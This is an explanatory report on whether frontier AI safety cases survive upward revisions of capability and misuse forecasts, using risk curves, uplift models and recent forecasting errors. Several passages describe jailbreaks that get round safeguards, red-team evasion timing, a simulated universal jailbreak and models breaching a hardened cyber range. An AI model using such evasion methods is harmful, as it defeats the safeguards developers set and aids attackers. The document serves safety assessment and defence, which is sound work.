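# Robustness of AI safety cases to upward revisions of capability and misuse forecasts

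## What is a safety case, and how does it depend on forecasts?

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. Nuclear plants, railways and offshore oil installations have long operated under them. Since 2024, researchers, governments and some developers have tried to apply the practice to frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems. Typically, the developer writes the case before a major decision such as releasing a model, an independent reviewer examines it, and a board or regulator then decides.

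A safety case for an AI system nearly always relies on forecasts of what the model will be able to do over the coming months, how many people will try to misuse it and how often they will succeed. Any of these forecasts can turn out too low. A safety case is robust to an upward revision if its conclusion still holds once the higher forecast replaces the old one. How large a revision it can withstand depends a good deal on what the developer set out to prove.

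### Claim, argument and evidence

Safety cases are often divided into claims, arguments and evidence. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines a claim as a true-or-false statement about a property of something, an argument as the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim, and evidence as an artefact that establishes facts (such as a set of test results).

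Suppose a developer claims that its chatbot cannot guide an untrained person through making a dangerous pathogen. The evidence is that the chatbot failed a set of laboratory-planning tasks, even after engineers trained it specifically to pass them. The argument is that nobody could complete the project without help on those tasks, so a chatbot that fails them cannot provide the necessary help. If a critic finds a way to make the pathogen that skips those tasks, the argument fails even if every test result is correct.

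Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, list two further components. The objective defines "safe enough", and the scope sets the conditions under which the argument is valid. They presume that a system is unsafe until someone argues convincingly otherwise. In their sample case, for a model that anyone with a free online account can use, the objective is a less than one in ten million chance per year that the model causes an event that kills 1,000 people or more. The scope includes a buffer for a year of expected gains from better prompting and surrounding software, and for gains from further training. Once real progress has used up the buffer, the developer has to write a new safety case, so the sample case depends on a forecast of capability growth.

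### From nuclear power to frontier AI

Britain formally introduced the safety case for its nuclear industry in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). Assurance in energy, petrochemicals and transport had traditionally meant following specific design rules. After a run of accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, critics objected that these rules gave developers little reason to examine the overall safety of their systems, and the safety case spread as the alternative. Buhl and colleagues report the criticism that safety cases give false assurance because good ones are so hard to write or review. They also concede that there is little empirical evidence on how well safety cases work, though most practitioners think they are effective.

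*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, March 2024) was the first detailed proposal for using safety cases for advanced AI. It defined the goal as keeping the estimated probability of catastrophe over a fixed "deployment window" below an acceptable threshold, such as 0.1 percent. It sorted the available arguments into four kinds: the system is unable to cause a catastrophe, control measures prevent the system from causing one, the system behaves well despite being capable of harm, or credible AI advisers judge the system safe. In the same year, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) began a programme of safety case "sketches" because it thought nobody could yet write a full case for models much more advanced than those of the day. In October 2024, Buhl and colleagues described how companies and regulators could use safety cases.

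Researchers writing in 2026 criticize how safety cases were carried over from other industries to AI. Feakins and colleagues, who come from the older field of safety assurance, object that most AI safety cases justify a release after the fact: the developer tests the finished model, finds nothing unacceptable and argues from there. They point out that aerospace engineers justify an aircraft by the decisions they made throughout its design, with tests as one step among many. Feakins and colleagues want developers to maintain a safety case from the start of development until the system is retired. This matters for forecasts because a case written once, at release, keeps the forecasts of that day. Lee and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the technology, since developers discover what a model can do after they have trained it, and a company that builds on another firm's model may find that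 the supplier has changed it without notice.

Developers describe the full safety case as a goal they have not yet reached. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and proposes that structured safety documentation should be a condition for continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). The guidelines do not cover deploying models inside or outside the company, as The Indian Express noted in *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* (2026).

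### Risk as a curve

To see how a revised forecast affects a safety case, we need a definition of risk that separates likelihood from severity. *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk* (Kaplan and Garrick, 1981) provides the standard one. A risk analysis answers three questions: what can go wrong, how likely it is, and what the consequences would be. Each answer is a triplet of scenario, likelihood and damage, and the risk is the full set of triplets.

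The table applies this to an imaginary AI system, with invented figures. The likelihood column gives the hazard frequency (the expected number of harmful events of that kind per year), and the damage column gives the severity (the damage from one event).

| Scenario | Events a year | Damage per event | Expected damage a year | Events a year at least this bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud campaign | 10 | $1 million | $10 million | 10.101 |
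| Hospital network shut down | 0.1 | $100 million | $10 million | 0.101 |
| Regional power grid attacked | 0.001 | $10 billion | $10 million | 0.001 |

The last column is the running total of the frequencies, starting from the bottom row and working up. Plotted against damage, it forms a staircase that falls from left to right. Smoothing the staircase gives the exceedance curve, which shows the expected number of events per year that exceed each level of damage. Kaplan and Garrick plotted probabilities instead of frequencies. For rare events the choice hardly matters, since an expected 0.001 events a year is very nearly a one in a thousand chance of an event in that year. It does matter at ten events a year, because a probability cannot exceed one.

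Many engineers summarise risk more briefly, as probability multiplied by damage. TU Delft's *Definition of Risk*, a page of an engineering textbook, gives this expected value, in euros per year, alongside the more general definition. Kaplan and Garrick thought the product misleading. Each of the three rows in the table contributes $10 million a year, yet small, regular losses from fraud are very different from a one in a thousand chance of losing a power grid. Kaplan and Garrick preferred to say that risk is probability *and* consequence, and that the curve itself is the risk.

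Two features of their account matter when forecasts are revised. First, they used "frequency" for the measurable outcome of repeated trials and "probability" for a degree of belief. No one has a thousand years of data on AI-assisted grid attacks, so the 0.001 in the table is a guess about a frequency, and a full statement of the risk would be a family of curves showing how uncertain that guess is. An upward revision can therefore mean that the danger has grown, or only that analysts have learned more about an existing danger. Second, they included a residual row for scenarios nobody has thought of, to which the analyst must also assign a probability. Without that row the list is incomplete, and there is no reason to expect the missing scenarios to be mild.

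### The risk threshold

A risk threshold is the level of risk above which the developer or the regulator says the system may not be used. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) collects examples from other industries. In American aviation, a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant per year and broadly acceptable below one in a million. Many industries require operators whose risk falls between two such limits to reduce it as far as is reasonably practicable. A threshold can be a single pair of likelihood and severity or a line of such pairs drawn across the exceedance curve, with lower maximum frequencies for worse events.

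Frontier AI has no agreed threshold for acceptable risk. The 0.1 percent figure from Clymer and colleagues and the one in ten million from Buhl and colleagues are both illustrations, and the two papers define catastrophe somewhat differently. A system with an estimated risk of one in a million a year would meet the first threshold even if the estimate were a thousand times too low (taking the deployment window as a year), but it would exceed the second by a factor of ten. Koessler and colleagues judged AI risk estimates too unreliable to settle decisions by themselves. They advised companies to rely mainly on capability thresholds, which are limits on what a model can do, and to use risk thresholds to help set them. A capability threshold still depends on a forecast, though a less visible one, because someone has to judge how much harm a model just under the limit would lead to.

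### Two top-level claims

A safety case has a top-level claim that the rest of the case has to support. One form is "expected harm is below *T* a year", where *T* is the risk threshold. Expected harm is the area under the exceedance curve, $30 million a year in the table, so it depends on every frequency and every severity. The one in ten million objective is similar, but it limits the height of the curve only at 1,000 deaths. It also depends on how often harmful events happen.

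The other form, a consequence bound, is "no single event can exceed *C*", where *C* is a stated amount of damage. It concerns only the right-hand end of the curve, which Kaplan and Garrick labelled the "maximum possible damage". If every frequency in the table tripled, the expected harm would rise from $30 million to $90 million a year, but the maximum possible damage would stay at $10 billion. A developer who can prove a consequence bound, for instance by limiting what the system can reach, does not need a forecast of misuse attempts to support it.

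The meaning of such a claim depends on how "can" is interpreted. In *Risk Assessment*, Haugen and Rausand distinguish the worst-case scenario, which is the most damaging one physically possible, however unlikely, from the worst *credible* scenario, which is the most damaging one an analyst considers reasonably believable. Only a bound on the worst credible scenario depends on a judgement of likelihood, so when forecasts worsen, analysts may have to include scenarios they had dismissed as incredible.

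A bound of *C* on the damage from any one event limits expected harm to the hazard frequency multiplied by *C*. It does not limit the number of events, and a hundred events could do a hundred times *C* in damage. Anyone who wants a limit on yearly harm therefore still has to forecast the frequency, though no longer the severity.

### Where the forecasts enter

For the first kind of claim, a simple estimate of misuse risk multiplies three numbers. Say that 200 people a year try to use a model for a certain kind of attack, that 1 percent of them succeed and that each success does $5 million of damage. That makes two events and $10 million of expected harm a year. (A fuller model would count only the uplift, meaning the increase in risk that is due to access to the system.)

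The 1 percent figure depends on the model's capability, which the developer must estimate both for the present and for the rest of the period that the case covers. For the present, testers measure what they can get the model to do. Clymer and colleagues warn that a red team, a group that the developer asks to attack its own system, will probably miss the best software to wrap around the model for a given task, so the developer has to argue that the team came close enough to what real attackers would find. Over the rest of the period, users learn better techniques and the developer may modify the model. The buffer in Buhl and colleagues' sample case is a forecast of this later capability.

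The 200 is a forecast about people. Koessler and colleagues list factors that affect risk apart from what the model can do, including the number, capacity and willingness of malicious actors and how well society has prepared. Tests on the model alone cannot measure any of these. Preparedness also affects the last number, because the damage from a successful attack depends on how quickly the victims notice and recover.

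### Robustness as a number

Let *R* be the estimated risk and *T* the threshold, and suppose new evidence multiplies one of the forecast quantities by a factor *k*. If risk is proportional to that quantity, the new estimate is *kR*, and the safety case still holds if *kR* ≤ *T*. The safety margin is *T*/*R*, the largest *k* for which the case holds.

With *R* at $10 million a year and *T* at $40 million, the margin is 4. If the number of attackers turns out to be three times the forecast, the estimate rises to $30 million and the case still holds, but at five times the forecast it reaches $50 million and the case fails. The effects of separate revisions also multiply. If there are two and a half times as many attackers and each is twice as likely to succeed, risk rises fivefold and the case fails, although it would have survived either change alone.

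Proportionality often fails, most awkwardly for capability. Suppose that an attack has five independent steps and that an attacker with the model's help completes each one 40 percent of the time. The chance of completing all five is 0.4 to the fifth power, or about 1 percent, as in the example. If the model improves until each step works 80 percent of the time, capability by that measure has doubled, but the chance of completing the whole attack rises about 32-fold, to about 33 percent, and expected harm passes $300 million a year. A margin of 4 does not cover that increase. In other cases, harm rises less than proportionally. For example, a chance of success that is already 50 percent can at most double, however much the model improves.

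A consequence bound has no margin of this kind, because *k* does not appear in it. If no single attack can do more than $5 million of damage, that stays true whether 200 people try or 20,000. A revised forecast affects the bound only if it changes something the developer used to derive it. The developer may well have used an estimate of what the model can do, in which case the same news that raises the estimated frequency of attacks also puts *C* in doubt.

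## How have forecasts of AI capability and misuse been revised?

Tests usually settle capability forecasts within a few years, but almost nothing settles forecasts of rare, catastrophic misuse. Since 2024, forecasters have repeatedly underestimated how fast capability would grow, though some well-known forecasts overestimated it. The record for misuse forecasts is much thinner and includes at least one downward revision.

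### A survey of biological risk

Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) asked about both capability and misuse in *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, a survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 "superforecasters", people with strong records in geopolitical forecasting tournaments. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study, *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, participants estimated the chance that a human-caused epidemic would kill more than 100,000 people in 2028. They then estimated it again under thirteen scenarios, each assuming that large language models, the technology behind chatbots, had shown a particular capability by early 2026. Of the experts, 59 percent reported expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology.

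The median expert put the baseline risk at 0.3 percent a year. The median rose to 1.5 percent if AI matched the best of five teams of virologists at troubleshooting virology experiments. Experts therefore expected a model that good to add roughly 1.2 percentage points to the annual risk.

Most participants thought AI would not reach that level until after 2030. The institute then ran the test with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and found that OpenAI's o3 had reached it by April 2025, within months of the survey and at least five years earlier than most participants had forecast.

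The experts gave the 1.5 percent figure for a hypothetical world, and the summary does not report that they adopted it when they heard about o3, so the figure does not establish what the risk was all along. Someone who learns that a model has passed a test years early might raise their estimate of the danger, or decide that the test was a poorer guide to danger than they had thought. The fivefold increase is best read as how much one capability result could raise a misuse forecast if the forecaster trusts the test.

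In the same survey, the median expert estimate of annual risk was 1.25 percent if AI enabled half of all non-experts to synthesise influenza virus, and 0.4 percent if two safeguards were also in place. Developers would have to keep the weights of frontier models (the numbers that make up a trained model) private and guard the models against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get round a model's restrictions. Companies that sell synthetic DNA and RNA would have to screen their customers and orders. Together, these safeguards would remove about nine-tenths of the increase in risk. New information about policy can therefore change a misuse forecast as much as new information about models, and a safety case that uses the lower figure also relies on a forecast that both safeguards will be in force.

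### The length of cyber tasks

AISI tracks progress in hacking by "time horizon", the length of task that a model completes 80 percent of the time. It measures the length of each task in its test suite by estimating how long a human expert would need. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a time horizon of 16 minutes.

AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) reports that in November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks AI models can complete autonomously was doubling every 8 months. In February 2026, it revised the doubling time to 4.7 months, counting from late 2024. Two newer models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, then substantially exceeded both trends. AISI could not tell whether these results were an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend.

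Shortening the doubling time from 8 months to 4.7 months raises a year's growth in task length from 2.8-fold to 5.9-fold. A developer who had set aside a buffer for one year of growth at the November rate would use it up in about seven months at the February rate.

AISI timed human experts on only a little over a third of the tasks and relied on experts' guesses for the rest. Only six tasks take eight hours or more, and the newest models solved nearly all of them, so the suite cannot measure the upper limit of their abilities. AISI also capped each attempt at 2.5 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) to keep results comparable over time, which understates what the models can do with a larger budget. The trend is based on a small number of models, but the February estimate stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months, well below 8, when any one of them is left out.

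Other researchers found similar rates. AISI used data from METR, a non-profit that measures time horizons for software work, to calculate a doubling time of 4.2 months since late 2024. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months* describes a study by the firm Lyptus Research, which found that hacking ability had doubled every 9.8 months since 2019 but every 5.7 months since 2024. The same data can give either figure, depending on the start year. In early 2025, when the faster period was only months old, choosing the longer series would have looked prudent.

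AISI acknowledges that these results don't show how well the models do against real, defended systems. Its tasks are self-contained exercises, and it says its fitted curve is neither a prediction nor a law. These caveats leave the level of risk very uncertain, but they barely weaken the finding that growth was faster than AISI had estimated in November.

Estimates can also change between releases. AISI found that a later version of Mythos Preview completed "Cooling Tower", a simulated network attack that no model had finished before, in 3 of 10 attempts. A developer that schedules its reviews around new model names would miss this kind of improvement.

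### A test that AISI expected to last

AISI built harder tests in 2026. The hardest, Zero Energy, simulates the network of a company doing sensitive commercial research. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains that Zero Energy, unlike an earlier test, has strong security controls and no planted way in. AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all twelve attempts. GPT-6 Astra solved it in every run it completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

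AISI made this forecast about its own test, with better access to unreleased models than almost any other forecaster has. The result was not the first surprise of the year. *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy”*, a Romanian news report from cursdeguvernare.ro based on AISI's statement, records that cyber progress in 2026 outpaced AISI's forecasts even though AISI kept raising them.

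Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists several conditions that limit what the result shows. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, no human defenders were watching the network, and AISI had disabled some Windows protections for technical reasons. A faulty router setting also gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. However, The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that AISI called its findings "a floor, not a ceiling", because larger budgets or better supporting software might well improve the results. The test therefore shows that AISI's capability forecast was too low, but it does not measure how often attackers would succeed against companies with working security teams.

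### Experts on the pace of progress

Since 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute has run a standing panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. It surveyed them between 20 April and 11 May 2026 for *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. One question was about the longest software task, on METR's measure, that any model would complete 80 percent of the time by the end of the year. The best result when the survey opened was 1.5 hours. The median expert forecast 3.4 hours and the median superforecaster 3.5.

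On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR added Mythos Preview to its chart at 3 hours and 6 minutes. Most of the growth the panel expected by December had happened by early May.

The panel's forecasts implied a slowdown. If task length had kept doubling every 4.2 months from 1.5 hours, it would have reached almost six hours by the end of 2026 and eight hours by early 2027. The median expert gave even odds of reaching eight hours by 2030, and the median superforecaster by 2028. A slowdown is plausible because exponential trends do end, but it is an optimistic assumption for a safety case, and a developer who makes it should have to defend it.

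### Forecasts of misuse

There is little evidence so far on how many people will try to misuse a model or how many will succeed, though capability affects both. Peter Haigh, deputy chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, responded to the Zero Energy result by saying that the newest models could possibly, and "perhaps likely", compromise some share of British company networks unaided. He advised organisations to treat any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date, Help Net Security reports. Computer Weekly's *AI-powered cyber attacks may be just months away, warn Five Eyes* (2026) reports that the cyber agencies of the Five Eyes countries (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) had already warned in June that assumptions about cyber risk can become outdated within months. Both warnings are upward revisions, but neither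 includes an estimate of how often attacks will occur. The Jakarta Post mentions AI-assisted attacks on the Canadian government, the European Commission and a British ministry, which confirm that misuse happens, but three incidents without a period or a baseline are not enough to calculate a rate.

Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it without the developer's monitoring, so the time these models take to catch up with the frontier limits how long a frontier developer's safeguards can help. AISI found in 2026 that the best open-weight model trailed the frontier in cyber capability by 4 to 7 months, down from the 6 to 10 months it had measured earlier. Haigh expects open models comparable to Astra during 2027. If a safety case assumes that nearly all attackers will have to get past the developer's safeguards, a shorter gap weakens that assumption even if the developer's model doesn't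 change.

At least one revision to forecasts of biological risk was downward. Most forecasters slightly lowered their estimates of the risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 after seeing the results of a laboratory trial of AI assistance, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*.

Nobody will be able to score these forecasts of epidemic risk soon. A risk of 0.3 percent a year means one event in about 330 years, and 1.5 percent means one in about 67. Under either estimate, the probability that 2028 passes without an epidemic is above 98 percent. Experts can learn from past errors in capability forecasts, but they could be wrong about the chance of a catastrophe by a factor of five for decades without anyone being able to prove it.

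### Errors in both directions

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared eighteen months of progress with forecasts by researchers, superforecasters, company leaders and himself. He concluded that nearly everyone except the company leaders had predicted slower progress than occurred. The Forecasting Research Institute (2025) found an earlier example of underestimation in its 2022 tournament, where superforecasters and experts both gave AI a small chance of the gold-level result it achieved at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025.

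The best-known forecast of fast progress is *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI automates programming and then reaches superintelligence during 2027. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) checked their own scenario in February and found that progress on its measurable predictions was about 65 percent as fast as they had described. They raised this figure to about 75 percent in a July update. The table compares their result with some of the others.

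| Quantity | Forecast | Outcome | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold-level result at the Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% chance (superforecasters), 8.6% (experts) | Achieved July 2025 | Forecasting Research Institute |
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics, by end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 | Todd |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, by end of 2026 | 23% (Todd) | 53% by end of 2025 | Todd |
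| Share of work tasks done with AI help, end of 2025 | 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% | Todd |
| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 | Todd |
| Large effects on GDP and employment by late 2026 | None (most forecasters) | None | Todd |
| Pace of progress in *AI 2027* | 100% | 65%, later about 75% | Lifland and Kokotajlo |

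Some other forecasters also lengthened their timelines in 2025 and shortened them again in 2026. The *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) slightly shortened the *AI 2027* group's timelines. On Metaculus, a website that pools its users' forecasts, the expected date for "weakly general AI" moved later between 2025 and 2026. Company leaders were also slightly too optimistic. Todd estimates that what they promised within six months tended to arrive in six to eighteen.

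Forecasters who expect general AI too early can still underestimate revenue or progress on a particular test. *AI 2027* forecast that the leading company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was actually earning around $65 billion. Safety cases mostly depend on forecasts of particular abilities over a year or so, and most errors in those forecasts have underestimated progress.

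### Is the next revision likely to be upward?

A forecaster who uses evidence well should not be able to predict the direction of her next revision. If she expects to raise her estimate next month, she already has a reason to raise it today. AISI's run of upward revisions in 2026 therefore suggests that it adjusted too little each time.

A more charitable explanation for the repeated upward revisions is uncertainty about which trend would hold. Todd recalls that in early 2025 nobody could tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would continue or fall back to the older trend, so he often forecast something halfway between. If the faster trend then continues, even a perfect forecaster will revise upward several times in a row as evidence comes in. Had progress slowed, the revisions would have been downward. Many of the misses about mathematics, programming and hacking may also share this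 cause, which would make them closer to one large error than a dozen separate ones, and so weaker evidence of a lasting bias than their number suggests. Todd reports that his own forecasts became more accurate after he corrected for the faster trend at the end of 2025. But AISI also knew about the faster trend by the spring of 2026, and Zero Energy still surprised it, so uncertainty about the trend probably doesn't explain every miss.

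Selection also exaggerates the pattern. Zero Energy made the news because it was beaten, and a test that held out as expected would have attracted little attention. Todd chose which forecasts to score, and he had argued in 2025 that general AI might well arrive by 2030. Capability tests also usually leave more room for surprisingly high scores than for surprisingly low ones, because researchers write them to be hard for current models and the best score on record cannot fall.

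The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel the same question twice, nine months apart, which allows a cleaner comparison. Panelists rated how large AI's effect on society would be by 2040, on a ten-point scale where credit cards rate 7 and electricity 8. Among those who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. About 15 percent of participants raised their answer by more than a point, and 11 percent lowered theirs by more than a point.

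## What does an upward revision do to a probability-based safety case?

A probability-based safety case claims that expected harm stays below a threshold, so any upward revision reduces its safety margin. The size of the reduction depends on which forecast rose. When a developer counts only uplift, a rise in the attackers' chance of success usually reduces the margin more than an equal rise in the number of attempts.

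The most detailed worked example of a probability-based safety case is *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025). It describes a hypothetical developer whose AI assistant, without safeguards, could meaningfully help someone cause large-scale harm. The developer can't argue that the model is incapable, so it argues that the safeguards make misuse take attackers too much time. The safeguards include training the model to refuse, filters on requests and answers, identity checks and account bans. The attackers are novices, people with little relevant experience and less than $30,000 to spend. An attempt counts only if the novice spends more than two weeks on it.

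### The uplift model

The model calculates yearly risk as

*R* = *aD* ∫ *p*(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*

Here *a* is the expected number of attempts a year, *D* is the expected damage per success and *t* is the time a novice spends on an attempt. *p*(*t*) is the chance that an attempt succeeds after time *t*, and *f*(*t*) describes how attempts divide between short and long ones. The integral is the average chance of success across all attempts. Suppose 80 percent of novices give up after one month, with a 0.05 percent chance of success, and the rest give up after six months, with a 0.30 percent chance. The average is then 0.10 percent.

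Uplift is the risk with the AI minus the risk without it:

*U* = *aD* ∫ [*p*<sub>AI</sub>(*t*) − *p*<sub>none</sub>(*t*)] *f*(*t*) d*t*

The paper's equation for risk without the AI uses the success curve for the unguarded assistant. This must be a slip, because the paper defines a no-AI curve just above it and describes the result as the risk with no assistant deployed. With the equation as written, uplift would compare a guarded assistant with an unguarded one. Since safeguards can only slow a novice down, uplift would never exceed zero and every assistant would pass.

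In the model, safeguards delay the novice. If a novice can make *Q* requests a day to an unguarded assistant, *r* requests take *r*/*Q* days. Getting the same requests past the safeguards takes *E*(*r*) more days. The novice reaches the same chance of success, but later. For example, if 100 requests would take 20 days without safeguards and evading the safeguards takes another 60, novices reach on day 80 the chance of success they would otherwise have had on day 20, and many will have given up by then.

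To estimate *E*(*r*), the developer pays a red team to get harmful requests answered and records how long each member takes. Real bans would keep interrupting the test, so members keep their accounts and the developer adds the time they would have lost to each ban. A separate team estimates that lost time by trying to get past the identity checks.

The delay can differ greatly between models. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two models released six months apart and finds that, for certain kinds of malicious request, one took 40 times as much expert effort to jailbreak as the other. The institute also found vulnerabilities in every system it tested. Better safeguards can therefore offset a rise in capability, but only until someone finds an easier way past them.

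### More attempts, or more successful ones

Suppose a developer forecasts 40 attempts a year and $1 billion of damage from each successful one. The average chance of success is 0.10 percent without the AI and 0.15 percent with it. Expected harm is therefore $40 million a year without the AI and $60 million with it, and the uplift is the difference, $20 million. The risk threshold is $50 million of uplift a year. The table shows what happens when one forecast changes and the others stay the same.

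| Revision | Risk without AI | Risk with AI | Uplift | Does the case hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $40 million | $60 million | $20 million | Yes |
| Attempts double to 80, with or without the AI | $80 million | $120 million | $40 million | Yes |
| Success with the AI rises to 0.25% | $40 million | $100 million | $60 million | No |
| Attempts double to 80, but only because of the AI | $40 million | $120 million | $80 million | No |
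| Success without the AI turns out to be 0.05% | $20 million | $60 million | $40 million | Yes |

Doubling the attempts doubles both risks, so it doubles the uplift, which is the difference between them. Raising success from 0.15 to 0.25 percent is a smaller change, about 1.7-fold, but it affects only the risk with the AI. That risk rises from $60 million to $100 million while the risk without the AI stays at $40 million, so uplift triples from $20 million to $60 million.

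The safety margin of 2.5 (the $50 million threshold divided by $20 million) therefore overstates how much the capability forecast can rise before the case fails. Uplift reaches the threshold when success with the AI reaches 0.225 percent, only one and a half times the original estimate. The overstatement is larger for an AI that adds little at first. If success with the AI were 0.11 percent, uplift would be $4 million and the margin 12.5, but the case would still fail if success slightly more than doubled.

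The two rows about attempts differ only in why attempts doubled. Clymer and colleagues use the same *a* with and without the AI, which fits a rise caused by, for example, a war or a new extremist movement, but not one caused by people who would never have tried without an AI to help them. All the harm these people do is uplift, even when their attempts would have succeeded without the AI's help. A developer who learns that attempts have doubled needs to know why before deciding whether the case still holds.

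The last row shows that overestimating how often novices succeed without the AI makes the AI look safer, because the AI then accounts for less of the estimated harm. So assuming a more dangerous world is not the cautious choice here, although it is in most risk estimates. If rival chatbots improve and the developer counts their help as part of the no-AI baseline, the uplift from its own AI may likewise fall even though total danger rises.

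### What the model holds fixed

Clymer and colleagues list six assumptions behind the model. They concede some are false but think developers can make all of them conservative. The right-hand column gives examples of how a more capable AI model might violate each one.

| Assumption in the model | How a more capable AI might break it |
|---|---|
| Novices succeed only if they spend at least two weeks on an attempt | The AI does most of the work, and a novice succeeds in days |
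| A fixed number of attempts occurs each year, spread evenly over time | Easier attempts, or news of a success, attract more people |
| Attempts are independent | One shared method helps many novices at once |
| The AI affects risk only through the time an attempt requires | The AI also increases the damage or persuades people to try |
| Novices make the same requests, in the same order, as they would to an unguarded assistant | The AI suggests a route that needs fewer guarded requests |
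| Novices aim for a fixed number of answers a day and gain little from more | Software agents put thousands of answers a day to use |

The case assumes that the AI can change risk only by changing how long an attempt takes, so *D*, the damage per success, must be the same with a weak assistant, a strong one or none. A separate assumption covers the number of attempts. A developer could make *D* conservative by setting it high enough for the most capable assistant the case covers, but choosing that figure requires a capability forecast, which the fixed *D* seemed to avoid.

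Other researchers let more inputs vary. Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built nine models of cyber attacks in which AI can change the number of attackers, how often they attack, their chance of success and the resulting harm. The general formula in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, by Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), allows for the same changes, but in their main calculation AI increases only the number of attacks and, for low-skilled and mid-level attackers, the chance of success. They keep the harm per successful attack constant, as Clymer and colleagues do, so neither result would show whether that harm rises with capability.

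Anterola and colleagues also show that a safety case can depend heavily on a single uncertain input. Using parameters chosen for illustration, they estimate that public access to a model as capable as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview would add about $68 billion a year in cyber harm. They compare this with a reference level of $1 billion, taken from laws that apply it to single incidents. Their estimate scales with total losses from cybercrime, which they put at $500 billion a year, with a plausible range from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Even at the bottom of that range, public access would add almost $14 billion, so a safety case for public release would fail across the whole range. If only vetted customers had access, the estimated harm would be below $1 billion at the central figure, but near the top of the range it would be too close to $1 billion to say whether it exceeds it. An upward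 revision of existing cybercrime losses could therefore cause a safety case for vetted access to fail, even if nothing new had been learned about the model.

### When the safeguards suddenly fail

Most of the revisions so far could happen gradually, but a new jailbreak can change *E*(*r*) overnight. In a simulation by Clymer and colleagues, novices begin attempts at random times, and on a chosen day a universal jailbreak appears (a method that gets any question answered as if the safeguards were gone). Novices partway through an attempt keep their progress and continue at the faster, unguarded rate. The simulation then records how the frequency of successes changes.

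In the published example, risk took three months after the jailbreak to cross the threshold. The developer had allowed itself one month to notice the problem and fix it, or restrict access if it couldn't, so it would have acted in time. Risk rises slowly because a novice may still need months of work to succeed, even though the jailbreak improves their prospects immediately.

Both periods are illustrative, since the authors chose the model's settings and call the one-month limit arbitrary. The example shows that a safety case can survive a total loss of safeguards if the developer reacts faster than attackers can finish. The developer also has a shorter forecast to defend. It claims that its evaluations put an upper bound on risk one month ahead, even if the safeguards collapse, whereas Buhl and colleagues' sample case needs a buffer for a year of capability gains.

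The simulation relies on three further assumptions:

- Once the safeguards fail, the assistant behaves like the unguarded version.
- The speed at which a novice's chance of success grows depends only on that chance so far and on which assistant is available.
- The jailbreak doesn't change the number or timing of attempts.

The last is the most doubtful, since a widely publicised jailbreak could well attract people who had not planned to try. More attempts would push risk over the threshold sooner. So would a more capable model, because novices would progress faster once the safeguards were gone. A developer that raises its capability forecast therefore has to rerun the simulation, even if the revised uplift is still below the threshold, because the three months may have shrunk to less than one month.

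Noticing the jailbreak also takes time. If a small group kept it secret for ten weeks, a developer with three months to respond would have about three weeks left. The UK AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, a summary of the paper, recommends a continuous signal of risk for this reason, such as constant red-teaming or cash rewards for people who report jailbreaks. The institute expects more people to look for ways around the safeguards over the life of a deployment. Many will not intend harm, but the methods they share can reduce *E*(*r*) for those who do.

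The argument doesn't work for fast attacks. If a jailbreak lets someone cause large-scale harm within days, a month is far too long. Clymer and colleagues leave such threats as an open problem. This limits how far the method applies to cyber attacks, some of which need only a few requests.

### Arguments from inability

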